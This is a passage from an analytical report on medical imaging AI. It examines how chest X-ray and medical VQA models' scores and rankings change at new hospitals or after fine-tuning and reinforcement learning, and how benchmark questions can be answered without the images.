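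Rafferty and Rajan, whose seven networks appeared earlier, also trained on MIMIC-CXR and tested on CheXpert. Their AUROCs were 0.76 to 0.89 on MIMIC-CXR but 0.50 to 0.58 on CheXpert. Across all twelve combinations of training and test datasets, 107 of 241 pairs of networks (44%), excluding ties, kept the same order. The network that scored highest on its own dataset also scored highest on the test dataset in one of the twelve combinations, about as often as a network picked at random would. The order almost completely reversed when networks trained on MIMIC-CXR were tested on the NIH images. The worst network on MIMIC-CXR, with an AUROC of 0.760, became the best on the NIH images with 0.741, while the best on MIMIC-CXR fell from 0.893 to 0.475.

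The move from Boston to Stanford can't by itself reduce a network to guessing, because the networks in the DINOv3 study lost less than 0.03 in the same move. Label conventions are also an unlikely cause, because the same software labelled both datasets. Rafferty and Rajan trained on about a fifth as many MIMIC-CXR images as the DINOv3 study, discarded some images of the common conditions to balance the classes, and used a somewhat different set of labels. These differences, or a mismatch in how they processed the images, may explain the collapse. Their study is still a warning to hospitals, which may also process images differently from a model's developers, but it is poor evidence of how much performance a well-prepared model would lose.

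Their results on thresholds are more convincing, because these hold even where the AUROC survived. Rafferty and Rajan chose the threshold for each disease that gave the best F1 on the training hospital's validation set, then left it unchanged. One network, ResNet101, lost almost none of its AUROC when it moved from the NIH images to PadChest, the Spanish dataset:

| ResNet101, trained on NIH images | NIH | PadChest |
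|---|---:|---:|
| AUROC | 0.913 | 0.895 |
| Sensitivity | 79% | 99% |
| Specificity | 84% | 9% |
| Macro-F1 | 0.711 | 0.268 |

F1 fell partly because several of the diseases are rarer in PadChest. But prevalence alone would not change specificity, and the network raised a false alarm on 91% of the images without the disease in question, averaged over the labels. In the sepsis contest, the order of the risk scores also held up better at a new hospital than the alarms did. The DINOv3 study can't confirm or contradict this pattern, because none of the metrics it reports for new hospitals depends on a threshold.

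### How often do scores drop?

Reviews of published studies show more broadly how often scores drop on external data, but not whether the models' rankings change. *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology* (Suleman, Mursaleen and colleagues, 2025) cites a review of 86 deep-learning algorithms in radiology, in which 81% did worse on external data and nearly a quarter lost at least 0.10 of AUROC. If new patients were as likely to be easier as harder and nothing else changed, about half the algorithms would do worse. The actual share is far too high to be chance, so the internal scores were probably too optimistic overall.

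Models typically show a modest drop in performance at a new hospital. *Radiology artificial intelligence*, an earlier systematic review, could compare internal and external performance in 77 studies. Performance fell by 6% on average and by 10% or less in 78% of the studies, but the results ranged from a 4% improvement to a 44% loss.

Suleman and colleagues' review found a median AUROC drop of about 0.03 across only six studies. One of these studies took a model for detecting broken necks from a contest run by the Radiological Society of North America and tested it on older trauma patients. Its sensitivity stayed about the same, at 86% compared with 85%, but its specificity fell from 94% to 70%. The new test included only 50 patients without a fracture, so the true specificity could plausibly be from about 57% to 83%.

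*Diagnostic Performance of Machine Learning for Systemic Lupus Erythematosus*, a 2026 review, found an average sensitivity of 0.92 in studies with only internal validation and 0.90 in those with external validation. But the 95% prediction interval for the external studies, the range where we would expect another such study's result to fall, was very wide, from 0.32 to 0.99. The two averages also come from different models, so the difference between them doesn't measure how much any one model's sensitivity fell.

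How much a score drops probably also depends on what changes between sites. *Machine Learning for Parkinson's Disease Biomarkers*, another 2026 review, lists a brain-scan model whose accuracy rose slightly at a new hospital, from 96.4% to 98.2%. A model that detected the disease from voices fell from an AUROC of 0.98 to 0.78 on other groups of speakers, including Italians. A handwriting model fell from a balanced accuracy of about 82% to between 38% and 65% on a language left out of its training data.

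These figures come only from the studies that did external validation, which were 9 of the 29 lupus studies and 31% of those in the earlier radiology review. Researchers may be less likely to publish a model that failed external validation, in which case the true drops are larger.

### When do rankings transfer?

The concordance index puts the contests and the chest X-ray studies on one scale. The sepsis and mammography figures are approximate because they were converted from rank correlations to shares of pairs, assuming that scores are roughly normally distributed.

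| Comparison | Metric | Pairs of models in the same order |
|---|---|---:|
| DINOv3 study, higher resolution | AUROC | 100% |
| Mammography, Washington and Sweden | AUROC | 94% |
| Sepsis, A and C | AUROC | 89% |
| Arthritis, three rankings | Error in damage score | 71–82% |
| Sepsis, A and C | Utility | 49% |
| Rafferty and Rajan, twelve combinations | AUROC | 44% |

The size of the average drop matters less for a ranking than how much the drop varies from model to model. Suppose one model is truly better than another by L at the first hospital, and that each model's drop at the new hospital varies independently around the average with a standard deviation of s. If the drops are normally distributed, the better model stays ahead with probability

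Φ(L / (s√2)),

where Φ is the same normal probability as in the shortcut example. The average drop cancels out.

In the DINOv3 results on CheXpert, the five drops in score had a standard deviation of about 0.002, so a model with a true lead of 0.005 would stay ahead at the new hospital about 96% of the time. When Rafferty and Rajan moved their networks from MIMIC-CXR to the NIH images, the standard deviation was about 0.155. With that much variation, even a model with a true lead of 0.02 would stay ahead only 54% of the time, little better than chance.

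It isn't clear how to predict which situation a hospital is in. The networks in each of these comparisons had all trained on the same dataset, so sharing a training set does not guarantee similar drops. A large lead is safer than a small one, but the leads at the top of a leaderboard are usually small. The metric also matters. For the sepsis entries, the AUROC ranking at A would have given hospital C a reasonable shortlist, as long as C then set the thresholds on its own patients. The utility ranking at A would have been no better than choosing at random.

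## Has tuning to a benchmark made the same model worse elsewhere?

Answering this question requires scores from the same model before and after tuning, which exist for ChexReason, the small chest X-ray model mentioned earlier. Its developers conclude that tuning improved its performance on one dataset but worsened it on another.

### Training ChexReason

Berger and colleagues started with MedGemma-4B, a Google model that accepts images and text and had already been trained on medical data. They trained it further on X-rays from MIMIC-CXR, the Boston dataset, which has 14 labels: twelve abnormalities, "support devices" (such as tubes and pacemakers) and "no finding".

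The first stage was supervised fine-tuning on 2,000 images. A larger model, Gemini 2.5, wrote a diagnostic explanation for each image. The researchers gave it the correct labels but told it to reason as if it didn't have them. Radiologists in Bonn reviewed 100 of these explanations, and the researchers revised the instructions until the reasoning was medically sound. They then trained MedGemma to reproduce the explanations, updating its language component but not the component that processes images.

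The second stage was reinforcement learning on 1,000 other images, using group relative policy optimization (GRPO). For each image, the model wrote four answers, each with reasoning and a list of labels. A program scored each list by its Jaccard similarity to the correct list, which is the number of labels in both lists divided by the number in either. An answer in the wrong format scored zero, and a very short one lost points.

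In standard GRPO, each answer's "advantage" is its reward minus the average reward of the group, divided by the group's standard deviation. Suppose the correct labels for an image are cardiomegaly (an enlarged heart) and pleural effusion:

| Model's answer | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---:|---:|
| Cardiomegaly, pleural effusion | 1.00 | +1.50 |
| Cardiomegaly | 0.50 | +0.12 |
| Cardiomegaly, edema | 0.33 | −0.35 |
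| No finding | 0.00 | −1.27 |

Training makes the words in answers with a positive advantage more likely and those in the others less likely. If all four answers earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the image. Berger and colleagues also limited how far each update could change the model and penalised it for moving away from the fine-tuned version. In early runs without these safeguards, the model had collapsed into repetitive answers.

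The reward depends mostly on how well the model's output matches labels that software extracted from the original radiologist's report, and not at all on whether the reasoning is right. The model is therefore also rewarded for copying that software's conventions and mistakes.

### The scores before and after

Berger and colleagues tested each version on about 500 images from CheXpert and about 500 from the NIH dataset. The NIH labels matched only nine of the 14 categories, so the published averages cover 14 labels for CheXpert and nine for NIH. The middle column below shows the CheXpert averages for the same nine labels, recalculated from the paper's score for each label.

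| Version | CheXpert macro-F1, 14 labels | CheXpert macro-F1, nine shared labels | NIH macro-F1, nine labels |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| MedGemma-4B | 0.362 | 0.302 | 0.243 |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 0.282 | 0.264 | 0.299 |
| After reinforcement learning (ChexReason) | 0.346 | 0.274 | 0.243 |

Based on the published averages, reinforcement learning raised the CheXpert score by 23% and lowered the NIH score by 19%. Supervised fine-tuning had lowered the CheXpert score and raised the NIH score.

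Berger and colleagues attribute this to label conventions. MIMIC-CXR, from Boston, and CheXpert, from Stanford, use the same 14 categories, so habits rewarded on MIMIC-CXR could also raise scores on CheXpert, but not on the NIH images, whose labels follow other rules. They suggest that Gemini's explanations had taught the model visual signs that don't depend on any one labelling system. They conclude that developers with few resources may do better with carefully chosen fine-tuning examples than with reinforcement learning aimed at a benchmark.

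### How solid is the reversal?

ChexReason's average score is the same as the original MedGemma's on NIH and lower on CheXpert. Reinforcement learning mostly reversed the effects of fine-tuning, so the argument that it did harm depends on comparing ChexReason with the fine-tuned version rather than the original.

The NIH averages are equal, but the scores on individual labels changed. MedGemma found no cases of pneumothorax in the NIH images, so its F1 for that label was 0. Fine-tuning raised it to 0.416, which accounts for more than four-fifths of the total NIH gain at that stage, and it was still 0.317 after reinforcement learning. The average on the other eight labels was 0.273 for MedGemma, 0.284 after fine-tuning and 0.234 after reinforcement learning. ChexReason was therefore worse than MedGemma on average across those eight labels, but its improvement on pneumothorax offset the loss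 in the overall average.

The CheXpert gain was 0.064 across all 14 labels but only 0.010 on the nine shared labels. About two-thirds of the 14-label gain came from "lung opacity", a broad label for abnormal white areas in the lungs. Fine-tuning lowered MedGemma's F1 on this label from 0.748 to 0.161, and reinforcement learning restored it to 0.743. The NIH test did not include the label, so it could not measure any similar recovery.

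A gain of 0.010 could easily be chance. Suppose ten images show a rare condition, and a model finds four of them and raises six false alarms, for an F1 of 0.40. Finding one more would raise that F1 to 0.48 and the average across nine labels by about 0.008, which is most of the gain.

The NIH drop of 0.056 is larger, and F1 fell on seven of the nine labels. But the published tables give no confidence intervals or numbers of positive cases, and the scores come from a single final model. If the change in each label's F1 had a standard error of 0.10 and the errors were independent, the average change would have a standard error of 0.033, and the drop would be less than two standard errors.

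The results on held-out Boston images are a further problem for the explanation. If reinforcement learning had fitted the model to MIMIC-CXR's conventions, its score should have risen clearly on other MIMIC-CXR images. On the validation set of such images, macro-F1 rose only from 0.253 to 0.258 in the best version saved during training, and it was down to 0.242 by the end of the run.

Reinforcement learning made the model report findings more readily. On the validation images, with all labels pooled, sensitivity rose from 37% to 46% and precision fell from 48% to 34%. A change like this can raise F1 on one dataset and lower it on another without any change in diagnostic skill.

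Suppose a model finds 50% of the cases of a disease with a specificity of 95%. After training, it reports the disease more readily and finds 80% of cases with a specificity of 79%. Both results can come from the same risk scores with different thresholds, in which case the AUROC stays at 0.88. F1 rises from 0.62 to 0.70 if 30% of patients have the disease, but falls from 0.41 to 0.28 if only 5% have it.

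Threshold changes may explain the results for cardiomegaly. The model's F1 for cardiomegaly rose from 0.442 to 0.664 on CheXpert and fell from 0.440 to 0.312 on NIH. Cardiomegaly is about five times as common in the full CheXpert dataset as in the full NIH dataset. Edema doesn't fit this explanation, because it is also more common in CheXpert but its F1 fell on both datasets. Threshold changes are therefore probably only part of the explanation.

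Finally, the hospital and the label convention both changed between the two test sets. All the training images came from Boston, so the CheXpert images were also from an outside hospital. A change of hospital therefore doesn't always erase the gain. But the NIH images could be harder for ChexReason because of their labels, scanners or patients. Radiologists would have to label both sets by the same rules to separate these explanations.

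### Does NVIDIA's model show the same failure?

Berger and colleagues see a similar pattern in NV-Reason-CXR-3B, an NVIDIA model trained on far more data. In their tests it scored 0.755 on CheXpert and 0.297 on NIH. They infer that the problem probably comes from this use of reinforcement learning and not from the small scale of their own experiment.

These two scores show how one finished model performed on two datasets, so they are not a before-and-after comparison. Part of the difference again comes from the labels. On the nine shared labels, NV-Reason scores 0.688 on CheXpert. Its NIH score is much lower, but it is almost equal to the best NIH score in the study, 0.299.

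The same tests included Qwen2.5-VL-3B, the general-purpose model that NVIDIA started from, which scored 0.228 on CheXpert and 0.062 on NIH. NVIDIA's trained model scored higher than Qwen on both datasets, so its lower score on NIH than on CheXpert isn't evidence that the training made it worse on NIH. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning, because NVIDIA used supervised fine-tuning first.

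In NVIDIA's own paper, *Reasoning Visual Language Model for Chest X-Ray Analysis* (2025), Myronenko, Yang and colleagues tested the model on 518 CheXpert images after each of its two training stages. They first rewrote 100,000 MIMIC-CXR reports in the style of a radiologist thinking aloud and fine-tuned the model on them, then trained it with GRPO on about 227,000 cases.

| Version | Macro-F1, 14 labels |
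|---|---:|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 0.330 |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 0.497 |
| After reinforcement learning | 0.600 |

Reinforcement learning improved the model's results at Stanford, which supplied none of the training data. Radiologists labelled the Stanford test images by hand, so the model couldn't have gained just by copying the labelling software's errors. However, the categories were the same as in training, and Myronenko and colleagues didn't test the model on NIH labels.

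The two papers also report different scores for the same models. NV-Reason scores 0.600 in NVIDIA's paper and 0.755 in the later one, although both used 518 CheXpert images. For MedGemma-4B, Myronenko and colleagues found an average of 0.494 on five common abnormalities, while the label scores from Berger and colleagues average 0.345. Each gap is about 0.15, more than twice ChexReason's gain from reinforcement learning. Different prompts may explain much of the difference. Earlier work that Myronenko and colleagues cite found that asking about each label separately gave higher scores than asking for a full list.

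NV-Reason may still rely on shortcuts. In one case it reported a pneumothorax that wasn't there and, when asked for its evidence, cited a chest drain. A model's explanation may not reflect how it reached its answer, but Myronenko and colleagues suspect that NV-Reason learned to associate chest drains with pneumothorax from its training data.

### A clearer reversal from supervised fine-tuning

An experiment with a different kind of tuning produced a much larger reversal. In *MedVLM-R1*, Pan, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained two versions of Qwen2-VL-2B, another small general-purpose model, on 600 multiple-choice questions about MRI scans. They trained one with supervised fine-tuning on the correct answers and the other with GRPO. They tested both on 300 new questions for each of three types of image.

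| Version | MRI | CT | X-ray |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Original model | 62% | 51% | 53% |
| Supervised fine-tuning on MRI | 94% | 54% | 34% |
| Reinforcement learning on MRI | 95% | 70% | 69% |
| Random guessing | 25% | 30% | 26% |

Supervised fine-tuning raised accuracy by 32 points on MRI but lowered it by 19 points on X-rays, to not much better than guessing. With 300 questions, the standard error of that drop is at most about four points, so the choice of test questions can't plausibly explain it. (The paper's average implies an X-ray score of 30% instead of 34%, which would make the drop larger.) Both versions started from the same model and were tested on the same questions, so this is a reversal in the strict sense.

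Pan and colleagues' experiment doesn't test the model at a new hospital, though. A model trained only on MRI questions may lose the ability to answer questions about X-rays, and a developer who wanted an X-ray model would not train it this way. As far as their results show, they also ran each type of training only once.

The two studies had opposite results on which method transfers better. Fine-tuning improved ChexReason's performance on the outside dataset, but reinforcement learning then removed the gain. In the MedVLM-R1 study, reinforcement learning helped on the other image types, while fine-tuning hurt performance on X-rays. One likely reason is that the studies used different data for supervised fine-tuning. ChexReason's examples contained long explanations from Gemini, but the fine-tuned model in the MedVLM-R1 study trained only on final answers, so it could reduce its training error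 by memorising which answers tend to be right for MRI questions.

### Reinforcement learning that transferred

Lai, Zhong and colleagues (2025) ran a broader version of the same test in *Med-R1*. They trained Qwen2-VL-2B separately on each of eight types of medical image, including CT, ultrasound and retinal photographs, and tested each resulting model on all eight. Average accuracy was 38% for the original model, 54% after supervised fine-tuning and 70% after GRPO.

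Those averages include the image type each model was trained on, where GRPO reached 97%. Excluding that type, the average after GRPO is 66%. The trained model did better than the original in all 56 pairings of a training type with a different test type.

Every question came from the same collection, OmniMedVQA, so the questions and wrong options are written in a similar style across the tests. Some of the gain may come from learning that style. A version that gave only an answer letter, with no reasoning, did slightly better overall, at 72%, which supports this. Training on one part of a benchmark can help on its other parts, but these results don't show what would happen at another hospital or under another label convention.

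A more recent chest X-ray model did improve on a separate benchmark. *X-Ragent* (2026) combines GRPO with tools for enlarging parts of an image or looking up medical knowledge. The model was trained without data from ChestAgentBench, a set of 2,500 questions, but reached 71.7% accuracy on it, 16.6 points above the model it started from. Some of this gain may come from the tools rather than from reinforcement learning.

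*When Does RL Help Medical VLMs?* (Jeddi, Shaban and colleagues, 2026) is the most useful study of when such gains transfer. It compares a model's accuracy when it gives a single answer with its Pass@16, the probability that at least one of 16 sampled answers is right. A model with a Pass@16 of 90% and an accuracy of 40% can often produce the right answer but doesn't do so reliably.

GRPO can raise accuracy in such a case because some of the sampled answers earn a reward, and training makes those more likely. If the right answer almost never appears, there is much less to reward. Jeddi and colleagues trained models to identify organs on CT scans seen from one direction and tested them on several other tasks. Accuracy often improved on scans from another direction, improved less on pneumonia X-rays, and hardly changed on microscope images. For the more distant tasks, Pass@16 sometimes fell,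 especially in models without earlier medical fine-tuning. In those cases the model had become more consistent but not more accurate, and it no longer produced some right answers that it could produce before.

They also tested a way to avoid this. They started with OctoMed, which had already had extensive medical fine-tuning, and trained it with GRPO on 8,000 questions from the training set of the PMC-VQA benchmark. They then tested it on that benchmark and five others.

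| Benchmark | OctoMed | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---:|---:|
| PMC-VQA (used for training) | 55.5% | 59.0% |
| MMMU | 56.5% | 62.9% |
| MedXpertQA, image questions | 35.0% | 34.5% |
| PathVQA | 63.0% | 65.5% |
| SLAKE | 84.0% | 88.0% |
| VQA-RAD | 79.0% | 79.0% |

After training on one benchmark, the model scored higher on three of the other five, the same on one and half a point lower on the last. Several of these differences are small enough to be due to chance, but there is no sign of a general decline.

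MedVLThinker-7B, another model in the comparison that uses reinforcement learning, beat the Qwen model it was built from on two of the six benchmarks but did worse on the other four. Its accuracy on VQA-RAD was 64%, compared with 74% for the Qwen model. The gains and losses that come with this method seem to depend on the starting model and the training data.

### Training for longer

Other kinds of tuning besides reinforcement learning can also go too far. Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022) studied the simplest kind, continued training on the same data, in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*. Their main example was Camelyon17, a dataset of microscope images of lymph nodes in which a model has to detect tumour tissue. Some of its test images come from a hospital that supplied no training data.

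Researchers took ten networks already trained on the dataset and retrained only the last layer of each for one to ten passes through the data. With ten random starting points for each network, this gave 1,000 models. For nearly every network, the models retrained for more passes were slightly more accurate on images from the training hospitals but less accurate on images from the new hospital.

The gains at the training hospitals were very small, so Teney and colleagues also used a method that produces more varied models. It trains 24 copies of the last layer together and penalises them for relying on the same features. As accuracy at the training hospitals increased across these models, accuracy at the new hospital first rose and then fell. The earlier example of a classifier with one real sign and one shortcut showed the same rise and fall.

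Earlier large studies had found no such trade-off. Teney and colleagues argue that those studies compared networks at the end of training, when all of them had similar scores on the original data. When they plotted only their own models with ten passes, with all ten networks on one graph, the trade-off was no longer visible because the differences between networks were larger than the changes within each one.

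Teney and colleagues found inverse patterns to some extent in four of five other datasets. The exception was the only other medical one, in which models use hospital records to predict whether a patient will soon be readmitted. Scores on older and newer records mostly rose together, so a developer who chose the model with the best score on the older records would have lost very little performance on the newer ones. They say it is difficult to estimate how common the trade-off is.

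Tuning a model to a benchmark may be more likely to make it worse elsewhere when the training data has wrong labels. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024) tested this on images of handwritten digits, where colour served as a shortcut. Models that did better on the original data also did better on new data where the shortcut was weaker if few training labels were wrong, but did worse on it if many were. This reversal didn't happen when training stopped before the models had memorised the wrong labels. Chest X-ray datasets also have shortcuts and labelling errors, but the amount of error needed to cause the reversal may be different.

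### Adding another hospital's data

Developers often try to make a model more reliable by training it on data from more hospitals. In *When More is Less*, Compton, Zhang and colleagues (2023) tested whether this works for chest X-rays. They trained a standard network on one of four public datasets, then trained the same kind of network on that dataset plus a second one. They tested both networks on patients from the two hospitals. The 12 ordered pairs of hospitals and nine labels gave 108 comparisons.

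The test patients were divided into four groups, those with and without the disease at each hospital, and accuracy was recorded for the group where it was lowest. Adding the second hospital's data lowered this worst-group accuracy in 47 of the 108 comparisons. This is surprising because the added data came from one of the hospitals in the test.

The likely cause is the shortcut that Zech and colleagues found, in which a model uses the hospital to predict the disease. Pneumonia, for example, is more common in MIMIC-CXR (6.8%) than in the NIH data (1.3%), so the shortcut helps with MIMIC-CXR patients who have pneumonia and NIH patients who don't, but it hurts the other two groups. In 37 of the 47 comparisons where the worst group did worse, accuracy rose in the groups the shortcut would help and fell in the groups it would hurt.

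Part of the drop may come from the decision threshold. The worst-group accuracy for pneumonia had a median of 0.16, so the networks were probably missing most of the patients with pneumonia in at least one hospital. Adding a hospital where the disease is rare would make a network predict it less often, and the drops tended to be larger when the added hospital had a lower prevalence. A lower threshold might identify some of the missed patients, but the network would still rely on the shortcut.

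This experiment shows how a reasonable attempt to improve a model can harm some patients. But it compares two separately trained networks, so it isn't a case of one model getting worse as its developers tune it.

Compton and colleagues also tried to remove the shortcut by discarding images, mostly of patients without the disease, until prevalence was equal at both hospitals. This improved worst-group accuracy in 45 of the 47 comparisons where adding the second hospital's data had done harm. In 33 of the 47, the network then beat the one trained on a single hospital, but in the other 14, training on a single hospital was still better. Balancing also lowered worst-group accuracy in 26 of the 61 comparisons where the extra data had already helped, probably because it threw away useful images.

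## Can a model pass a medical test without using the evidence in the case?

Several of the benchmarks in the previous section contain multiple-choice questions about medical images, and a model can answer some questions like these from the text alone. Researchers can check how many by removing the images and asking the same questions again.

In *MedQA-MM*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran this check on 7,706 questions from six medical datasets. The table shows the average accuracy of 13 configurations of openly available models given only parts of each question.

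| What the models received | Average accuracy |
|---|---:|
| Image, question and answer options | 62.6% |
| Question and options | 54.0% |
| Image and options | 43.8% |
| Options only | 29.7% |

Removing the image cost about 9 percentage points, while removing the question text cost about 19.

### How questions give away their answers

It is sometimes legitimate for a model to answer from the text alone. A question may describe a patient's age, symptoms and test results, and a doctor could often make the diagnosis from those without seeing the scan. Doctors also use base rates, so if two diseases fit the description equally well, it makes sense to choose the more common one. But when a model answers this way, its score overstates how well it reads images.

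Other clues come only from the way exam questions are written. For example, writers often make the correct option longer than the others because they add details to make sure it is right. Wang and colleagues used a language model to rewrite the options to remove such clues without changing the correct answer.

| Clue removed | Questions | Change in accuracy |
|---|---:|---:|
| The correct option is longer or more specific than the others | 306 | −6.6 points |
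| Only the correct option gives a location, direction, range or similar detail | 101 | −4.8 points |
| Words such as "always" or "only" make wrong options implausible | 101 | −3.5 points |

After the length edits, the models chose the rewritten wrong options more often and the untouched wrong options less often, so the edits did not just make the questions harder overall. But the edits may also have made the rewritten options more medically plausible, which would explain part of the drop.

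Comparing the options with each other can also reveal the answer. Suppose they include bacterial pneumonia in the left lung, bacterial pneumonia in the right lung and viral pneumonia in the left lung. The last two each differ from the first in one detail, so the first is probably the correct answer, which the writer altered to make the others. Wang and colleagues trained a program to guess from the options and a few facts about them, such as which dataset they came from. On the MedThinkVQA dataset, it was right 58% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing.

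### A chest X-ray test passed without X-rays

ReXVQA is a benchmark of about 696,000 multiple-choice questions on chest X-rays. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small text-only model with three billion parameters, on 100,000 of the benchmark's public training questions with the images removed. On the held-out test, the model beat every frontier multimodal model in the comparison and beat the radiologists' average by more than 10%.

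Qwen2.5-3B came out about nine months before ReXVQA, so it is unlikely to have memorised the test questions beforehand. It must have learned patterns in how the training questions and options were written. These patterns also held in the test set because the same process had produced both sets. This is similar to the hospital shortcut in X-ray classifiers.

The result shows that a model can reach the top of this benchmark without any ability to read X-rays, though the other models may still have used the images. The comparison with radiologists is also uneven, because the model was trained on 100,000 questions of the same kind and the radiologists presumably had no such practice.

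Developers who train a model on such questions may reward the wrong skill. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) hypothesizes that reinforcement learning on medical image questions can raise accuracy while making the answers depend less on the image. A ReXVQA score could not reveal this change.

### How much of a score survives without images?

Asadi and colleagues also tested frontier models without extra training. They defined the "mirage score" as a model's accuracy without images divided by its accuracy with them. Four frontier models had average mirage scores of 70–80% across six benchmarks, three of which were medical or biological.

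This ratio includes answers that were correct only by luck. One of the benchmarks, VQA-RAD, consists of yes-or-no questions, so a model that learned nothing from their text would get about 50% right without images. If it got 70% right with images, its mirage score would be 50/70, or about 71%.

Subtracting chance accuracy from both accuracies before dividing them corrects for this. The table shows the corrected results, calculated from the paper's counts, for MedXpertQA-MM, a set of 2,000 medical questions with five options each.

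| Model | With images | Without images | Mirage score | Share kept after subtracting chance |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-5.1 | 65.5% | 43.9% | 67% | 52% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 65.9% | 49.2% | 75% | 64% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77.8% | 37.9% | 49% | 31% |

Gemini 3 Pro scored highest of the three with images and lowest without them, so its lead probably came from the images, though it may also have declined to answer more often when they were missing.

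The prompt's wording also affects the result. Without images, GPT-5.1 usually did better when the prompt didn't mention that they were missing than when researchers told it so and asked it to guess. Asadi and colleagues think the model picks up on extra patterns when it acts as if an image were there. It may also answer more cautiously when told to guess. In either case, a check that asks for guesses can underestimate how much the questions reveal about their answers.

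A model that answers a question without its image may also make up what the image shows. Asadi and colleagues asked several frontier models 200 questions about images they had not attached. On average, the models confidently described visual details more than 60% of the time. When the researchers asked Gemini 3 Pro for a diagnosis based on a heart tracing or a photograph of a mole that was not attached, its answers often included a heart attack or melanoma. If an image failed to upload in a hospital, a model could write a convincing report about a scan it never received. The models described missing images less often in their consumer apps than through the interfaces that software developers use.

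### Microsoft's stress tests

*The Illusion of Readiness* (Gu, Fu and colleagues, 2025) reports six stress tests run at Microsoft Research on GPT-5 and other models. Topol (2026), a cardiologist, announced in June that *Nature Medicine* had published the work, but the numbers below come from the 2025 preprint.

In the first test, researchers removed the images from 1,141 questions based on *JAMA*'s quiz series and 743 based on the *New England Journal of Medicine*'s (NEJM). They then repeated this with 175 NEJM questions that clinicians said nobody should be able to answer without the image. Many of these ask for the diagnosis and list five diseases, so random guessing would be right 20% of the time.

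| Model | JAMA, with and without images | NEJM, with and without images | 175 questions that need the image, with and without it |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-5 | 86.6%, 82.9% | 80.9%, 67.6% | 66.3%, 37.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 84.8%, 74.9% | 80.0%, 65.0% | 67.4%, 37.1% |
| o3 | 84.8%, 82.7% | 80.9%, 67.0% | 61.7%, 37.7% |
| o4-mini | 80.5%, 78.4% | 75.9%, 66.5% | 58.9%, 33.7% |
| GPT-4o | 69.9%, 68.9% | 66.9%, 37.3% | 46.3%, 3.4% |

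Clinicians who reviewed the benchmarks judged that most JAMA questions can be answered from the text, because they include a detailed case history. The small drops on JAMA are therefore not a fault in the models. GPT-4o's 3.4% looks worse than it is because the model usually refused to answer without the image, which is the right response but counts as an error.

GPT-5's results on the 175 questions are harder to dismiss. If it guessed at random whenever it couldn't identify the answer, it identified about 22% of the answers without the image and 58% with it. The image therefore accounts for most of its success, but a substantial part came from something else.

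Gu and colleagues looked for the source of that head start by shuffling the answer options. Without the image, GPT-5's accuracy fell from 37.7% to 32.0%, which they take as a sign that it relied on the position of the options. But this is a net loss of only ten questions, which could easily be chance if more than about 26 answers changed from right to wrong or the reverse. With the image, shuffling did not lower GPT-5's accuracy, which rose from 66.3% to 70.9%, a net gain of eight questions that they accept may be random variation.

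The fourth test gave a clearer result. The researchers replaced the wrong options, one at a time, with options taken from unrelated questions.

| Wrong options replaced | GPT-5 without the image | GPT-5 with the image |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 37.7% | 66.3% |
| 1 | 33.1% | 69.7% |
| 2 | 29.2% | 73.7% |
| 3 | 24.3% | 86.3% |
| 4 | 20.0% | 90.9% |

With unrelated options and no image, GPT-5's accuracy fell to exactly the level of random guessing, so the original options must have supplied the clue. GPT-5 may have picked the disease that had most in common with the others. It may also have memorised the question from the internet and identified it by its options, since nothing else distinguishes a question whose text says only "What is the diagnosis?" With the image, unrelated options made the question easier, as they would for a doctor.

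In another version, the researchers replaced one wrong option with "Unknown". Without the image, "Unknown" would have been the most sensible choice, but GPT-5's accuracy rose to 42.9%. The model seems to have ruled out "Unknown" and chosen among the remaining diseases.

### What happened when the image changed

For the fifth test, Gu and colleagues took 40 NEJM questions and replaced each image with one showing a disease listed among the wrong options, which made that option the correct answer. They left the text unchanged. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 83.3% to 51.7%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's fell from 80.8% to 47.5%. GPT-4o's rose from 36.7% to 41.7%.

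Gu and colleagues conclude that the models rely on learned associations between images and answers instead of interpreting the images properly. But the result is also good evidence that GPT-5 used the images. If it had ignored them, it would have repeated its original answers and scored at most 17% on the new images. Instead, it named the newly correct disease more than half the time.

Some of the models' errors also suggest misreading. In one example, Gu and colleagues replaced an image of a Chiari malformation, in which part of the brain extends into the spinal canal, with one of a brain aneurysm. All five models answered "Paget disease", which was wrong for both images. The researchers found the replacement images through a web search and acknowledge that some may have been harder to diagnose.

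In the last test, the researchers asked the models to reason step by step on about 100 questions, which lowered accuracy for every model except o4-mini. When they read the explanations, they found correct answers supported by visual features that did not exist. A plausible explanation is therefore poor evidence that a model used the image.

### A larger test with swapped X-rays

An image swap is more informative with a control, since a model may change its answer whenever it is given a different picture. Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026) included such a control in *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*. They tested eight systems on 2,548 yes-or-no questions about chest X-rays. Two of the systems were language models that received only the text, and one was an image classifier that received no text.

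For the 1,852 questions about whether a particular finding was present, the researchers replaced each X-ray with two from other patients. One had the same label for that finding and the other had the opposite label. They used three measures:

- The unrelated-image answer rate (UAR) is the share of a system's correct answers that stay the same when the new X-ray has the same label.
- The opposite-label flip rate (OFR) is the share of its correct answers that change when the new X-ray has the opposite label.
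- The swap specificity premium (SSP) is UAR + OFR − 100. It is 100 for a perfect reader and 0 for any system that gives the same answer whatever the image shows.

| System | Accuracy | UAR | OFR | SSP |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Image classifier (1,852 questions only) | 72.2% | 82.3% | 59.5% | 41.8 |
| Gemma-4-26B | 68.8% | 77.7% | 53.6% | 30.9 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 65.0% | 74.3% | 48.4% | 22.7 |
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | 58.2% | 76.1% | 53.5% | 29.6 |
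| MedGemma-27B, text only | 55.3% | 100% | 0% | 0 |
| LLaVA-Med-7B | 47.9% | 100% | 0% | 0 |
| Mistral-Small-4-119B | 46.6% | 86.4% | 15.0% | 1.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B, text only | 40.7% | 100% | 0% | 0 |

Gemma's figures don't add up exactly because it left some questions unanswered.

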